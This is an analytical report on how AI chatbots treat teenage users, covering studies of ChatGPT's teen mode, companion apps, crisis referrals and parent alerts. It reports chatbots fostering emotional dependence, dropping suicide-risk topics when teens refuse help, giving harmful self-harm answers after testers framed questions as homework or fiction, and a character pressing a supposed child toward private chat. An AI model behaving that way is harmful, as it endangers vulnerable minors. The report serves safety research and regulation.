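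Researchers rarely repeat a test after a company changes its product, but Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute did so with ChatGPT. It first tested teenage accounts in July and early August 2026. On 18 August OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for accounts it knows or suspects belong to 13- to 17-year-olds, and the institute ran the same prompts again. It used more than 4,000 prompts in total.

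In *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, Fowler (2026) reported mixed results. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play and encouraged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult more often than before. But among prompts that clinicians thought called for a crisis resource, the share of replies naming a hotline fell from 33% to 23%. Referrals to a specific professional fell from 68% to 58%. The comparison cannot show that the new mode caused the decline, since OpenAI may have changed the underlying model in the same weeks. Fowler works with the institute, which receives money from the technology industry, including makers of some products it tests.

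The institute also tested OpenAI's age prediction. Over a week, testers sent about 1,000 prompts from accounts registered to adults, mentioning puberty and middle-school homework and eventually saying they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in a reply but never switched the accounts to the teenage version. The test used too few accounts to estimate an error rate, but the failure is serious because the testers had stated the age that the prediction model was supposed to infer.

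### What an instruction about the user's age can change

A company that knows a user is a minor can add an instruction to the hidden text that guides the chatbot's replies. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps. Twelve clinicians helped design the scenarios and scoring. A language model played teenagers aged 13 to 17 and held 32,555 conversations, each up to 20 exchanges long, with the 18 models being tested. About half the conversations included an instruction that gave the user's age range and told the model to put safety first, avoid romance and discourage emotional dependence.

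The instruction cut the overall failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9%, but its effect varied greatly by subject:

| Type of failure | Without the instruction | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
| Romantic or sexual boundaries | 26% | 5% |
| Help with substance misuse | 56% | 22% |
| Response to indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |
| Response to self-harm | about 75% | about 75% |

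The models became better at avoiding what the instruction named, but no better at detecting hints. Many improvements were partial. On emotional dependence, 67% of the replies with the instruction only partly met the standard.

The teenager's behaviour also affected failure rates. The researchers copied a conversation at the point where the chatbot set a limit, then had the simulated teenager accept the limit in one copy and press on in another. Without the instruction, pressing on raised the failure rates for mental health diagnosis and substance misuse by about 12 percentage points each. Some models' written reasoning mentioned the danger, but the models dropped the subject because the teenager had already refused help.

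Clinicians judged the simulated teenagers realistic enough, but no actual teenager checked them. The test also accessed the models through the developer interface, without the safeguards or personas that a finished app adds, and it included no companion apps.

### Telling users they are talking to an AI

Disclosure helps most where users could mistake an AI for a person. On Linky, people and AI characters both send messages, and Rauh and colleagues could not always tell which messages came from people. On most companion apps, users already know they are talking to software and become attached anyway.

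*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) supports this. Participants in the randomised trial either chatted with Replika or played word games every day for three weeks. Those who wanted social connection saw the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it that way reported larger effects on their human relationships. They already knew it was a chatbot, so a notice saying so would probably have changed little.

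ChatGPT's teenage version includes reminders that it is an AI tool. When a tester wrote that friends thought she talked to it too much, it still replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me." Reminders are easy for a company to display and for a regulator to check, but they do not control the tone of the chatbot's next message.

### Break reminders

None of the evaluations above measured whether break reminders make minors stop chatting. But serious failures appeared within 20 exchanges, which a teenager could type in well under an hour, so a reminder every three hours would often come too late.

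It is also unclear how much an average user needs a break. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that the Replika trial, which had 183 participants, found no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games were more habit-forming than the companion. But people assigned to a chatbot may differ from those who seek one out because they are lonely.

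*Beyond Her* (Deng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) followed 102 adults who had used companion chatbots before. They chatted with characters on a research app for a week, then stopped for a week. Mood generally rose during a session. In one distressed group of ten people, symptoms of depression fell during the week of use and rose again afterwards, which the researchers interpret as a rebound. The evidence for this is weak because the group was small, the study had no comparison group that did not chat, and the published test statistic implies a p-value of about 0.29, not the reported 0.04. At most, the finding suggests that stopping can be unpleasant for some users, as it was for adults who lost their Replikas.

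### Crisis referrals

Referring users in crisis to support is one of the easier duties to test, and companion apps do it badly. Liao and colleagues found crisis-referral coverage of 5.4% for companion apps and 82.9% for general assistants. Older work cited by Saha and colleagues found that companions handled nearly 80% of simulated teenage crises inappropriately and referred the user to support in only 10%. The general assistants' much higher rate suggests that the technology is not the main obstacle.

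A chatbot's reply can refer a child to crisis resources and still be dangerous. In October 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Harm, formerly the Center for Countering Digital Hate, put 30 questions about suicide and self-harm, eating disorders and drugs to ChatGPT on each of four accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Brinsa, in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, reports that the group judged 49 of the 120 first answers harmful, and that some of these gave crisis resources alongside information that could help a child hurt herself. The number of harmful answers rose to 98 after testers pressed on, often by saying the question was for homework or fiction. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings and objected that researchers do not apply the method consistently across AI products.

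These tests count referrals but don't track what teenagers do with them. The harder part of the duty is deciding when to give a referral. Users could start scrolling past a hotline number that appears after every sad message, but a chatbot that shows one only after an explicit statement would miss the hints that Mock and colleagues tested.

### Filters for sexual content

The safeguards work best on sexual content. The instruction in Mock and colleagues' test cut romantic and sexual failures to 5%, and ChatGPT refused explicit role-play on teenage accounts before and after OpenAI introduced the new mode. A chatbot can recognise an explicit request from a few words, but a user's despair may take many messages to become apparent.

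Filters that check text after a model has written it are weaker. Saha and colleagues cite a 2025 test in which the best moderation system missed about one in three risky exchanges between young people and AI, though the test included risks other than sexual ones. A filter can also block one message without ending the exchange. A filing in Character.AI's bankruptcy describes a sexual exchange between a character who claimed to be 21 and a researcher posing as a 12-year-old. According to Brinsa, after the app filtered a message, the character tried to move the supposed child to a private chat. The exchange may predate the company's restrictions on minors.

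Sexual material can also reach users outside the conversation, as it did through Linky's notifications and character descriptions. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of role-play on Character.AI, therefore recommends safeguards on how people create and describe characters. It also warns that strict filters may push users to less regulated platforms. This is plausible because users have complained about too little sexual content, but their complaints do not show how many minors would leave.

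### Limits on emotional language and memory

Limits on emotional language have better experimental support than any other duty meant to reduce dependence. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied the degree of relationship-seeking behaviour in a chatbot. More relationship-seeking versions increased users' attachment, reliance and willingness to disclose personal information, even as the relationship became less satisfying over time. Because the researchers controlled the chatbot's behaviour, this is better evidence of cause than surveys, in which lonely people choose for themselves whether to use companions.

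Attachment peaked at a moderate level of relationship-seeking, so a rule that covered only extravagant declarations of love could miss the style that produces the most attachment. This gives some support to New York's broad restrictions, though it does not show that moderate warmth harms teenagers.

A chatbot may not follow such a rule even if it is in the company's policy. Under OpenAI's guidelines, ChatGPT should not encourage emotional dependence in teenagers or imply that it has feelings. In the institute's test conversations about friendship, ChatGPT's answers were no better after the launch than before.

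The evidence on memory limits is thinner. Neither Liao and colleagues nor Mock and colleagues compared the same chatbot with its memory on and off. One adult whom Deng and colleagues interviewed said that a companion's recall of earlier chats helped calm anxiety. Users of several apps complained in reviews when characters forgot things, which at least suggests that memory is part of the attraction.

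Memory limits could make danger harder to notice, as New York's rule might. In the institute's tests, ChatGPT alerted parents only on accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive subjects, which suggested to the testers that alerts depended on that history. Companies could keep a separate record for safety and bar the chatbot from using it to build intimacy, but the sensitive information would then stay on their servers.

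### Alerts to parents

A parent alert can bring in someone who can act, which no chatbot reply can do. On ChatGPT, software looks for signs that a teenager may hurt themselves, and trained reviewers decide whether to warn a parent whose account is linked. The warning does not include the conversation.

The alerts have been unreliable. Testers from the Youth AI Safety Institute discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, in some cases for an hour, without triggering an alert. They received four alerts on older accounts. OpenAI later said that its system can take several hours to start working after accounts are linked, but Fowler says that failures continued well beyond that. In the October test, researchers waited at least a day after linking the accounts. The British and Irish parents got warnings within 15 minutes of the first questions about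 suicide and self-harm, while the American and Canadian parents got none in the five days after testing ended.

A detector can raise false alarms as well as miss emergencies. Suppose a million teenagers have linked accounts and 1,000 of them are in immediate danger in a given week. A detector that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others would produce 900 correct alerts and 4,995 false ones. These rates are invented, but when real emergencies are rare, even an accurate detector will raise mostly false alarms. Human review can remove many of them, but it requires strangers to read teenagers' most private messages.

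Alerts also reach only the families that set them up. The best evidence comes from social media. Buffone and Froehlig, who used to work on age checks and youth safety at Meta and TikTok, cite 2024 figures showing that fewer than 1% of minors on Discord and Snapchat had a parent using the platform's monitoring tools.

Teenagers may also say less if they expect an alert. Mock and colleagues cite research showing that adolescents often fear that if they tell a health provider about a problem, the provider will call their parents. Privacy is part of a chatbot's appeal, so a girl who learns that ChatGPT may contact her mother could move to a companion app that has no alerts and, judging by the staged tests, gives much worse replies.

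Alerting a parent can endanger a minor who is abused at home. California's law makes an exception for such cases, but the company can apply the exception only if it knows about the abuse, and teenagers often disclose abuse late or not at all. The case for an alert is strongest when a reviewer sees an immediate threat to life and no sign of danger at home. For ordinary sadness or a question about sex, the likely loss of trust outweighs what a parent would gain.

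### Why a passed test can mislead

Because a chatbot's replies vary, a few clean conversations are weak evidence that its safeguards work. If it completes ten independent conversations without a failure, its true failure rate could be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To be equally confident that the rate was below 1%, a regulator would need about 300 clean conversations for each type of harm.

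The longest staged tests ran to about 20 exchanges, but dependence and trust build over many sessions, so even 300 short conversations would not reproduce six weeks of nightly chats. Deng and colleagues found that the timing of risky exchanges varied more among distressed users. Counting risky messages could also direct attention to the wrong people. Moderation software flagged about 24% of exchanges by the psychologically healthiest group and only 9% of those by the most distressed, perhaps because many of the flagged exchanges were violent role-play.

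Products also change faster than researchers can publish. Liao and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro by July 2026, and by November Mock and colleagues were reporting on GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon. Companies can nearly always reply that a critical test concerns an old version. That is sometimes a fair objection, but the ChatGPT results show that a newer version can be worse on some measures.

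Staged tests show what a chatbot can be led to say, while a company's own statistics estimate how often it says it. In 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* drew Meta's chatbots into sexual conversations by posing as teenagers. Meta called the test "so manufactured it's hypothetical" and said that sexual content made up 0.02% of replies to under-18s over 30 days, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s AI companions will cross the line with teens, researchers find*. At that rate, or one reply in 5,000, a teenager who received 100 replies a day would see a sexual one about every 50 days on average, though a few users probably receive most of them. The figure also depends on whether Meta knows which users are minors and on how it defines sexual content.

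### What a regulator would have to measure

To verify compliance, a regulator would need a different measurement for each duty:

| Duty | Measurement |
|---|---|
| AI disclosure | Whether minors notice and understand the notice |
| Break reminders | How often minors stop, and how soon they return |
| Crisis referrals | Share of crises that get a prompt referral with no harmful information beside it |
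| Sexual-content filters | Failure rate when a user persists, and rate in real conversations with minors |
| Emotional language | Share of goodbyes that meet with guilt or a plea to stay |
| Memory limits | Whether details from one session reappear in a later one |
| Parent alerts | Missed emergencies, false alarms and the delay before a warning arrives |

The tests would have to run on the finished app, using some accounts registered to minors and others where the user only hints at their age. The scenarios should include users who refuse help or rephrase a forbidden request, and the regulator should keep some scenarios secret so that companies cannot train for them. Clinicians would need to grade a sample of the conversations alongside the grading software. In Mock and colleagues' study, the grading model agreed with the clinicians' majority on 91% of judgements, but most of those judgements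 concerned only whether a criterion applied.

Companies hold much of the remaining data, including how often harmful replies reach real minors and how many alerts reviewers reject. An independent auditor could check those figures. Companies can evidently run large tests themselves, since The Decoder reports that Meta secretly sent thousands of crisis prompts, written as if by minors, to ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI. A regulator could require a company to repeat a fixed set of tests after each major update and report the results for each version.

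Measuring whether minors are better off would take longer. The *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) from JCOTS, Virginia's legislative commission on technology, recommends that lawmakers require transparency to build evidence, and that they review the effects of chatbot laws after passing them. Such a review could compare states with different rules, for example on chatbot memory. It would have to follow teenagers who leave a regulated app as well as those who stay.
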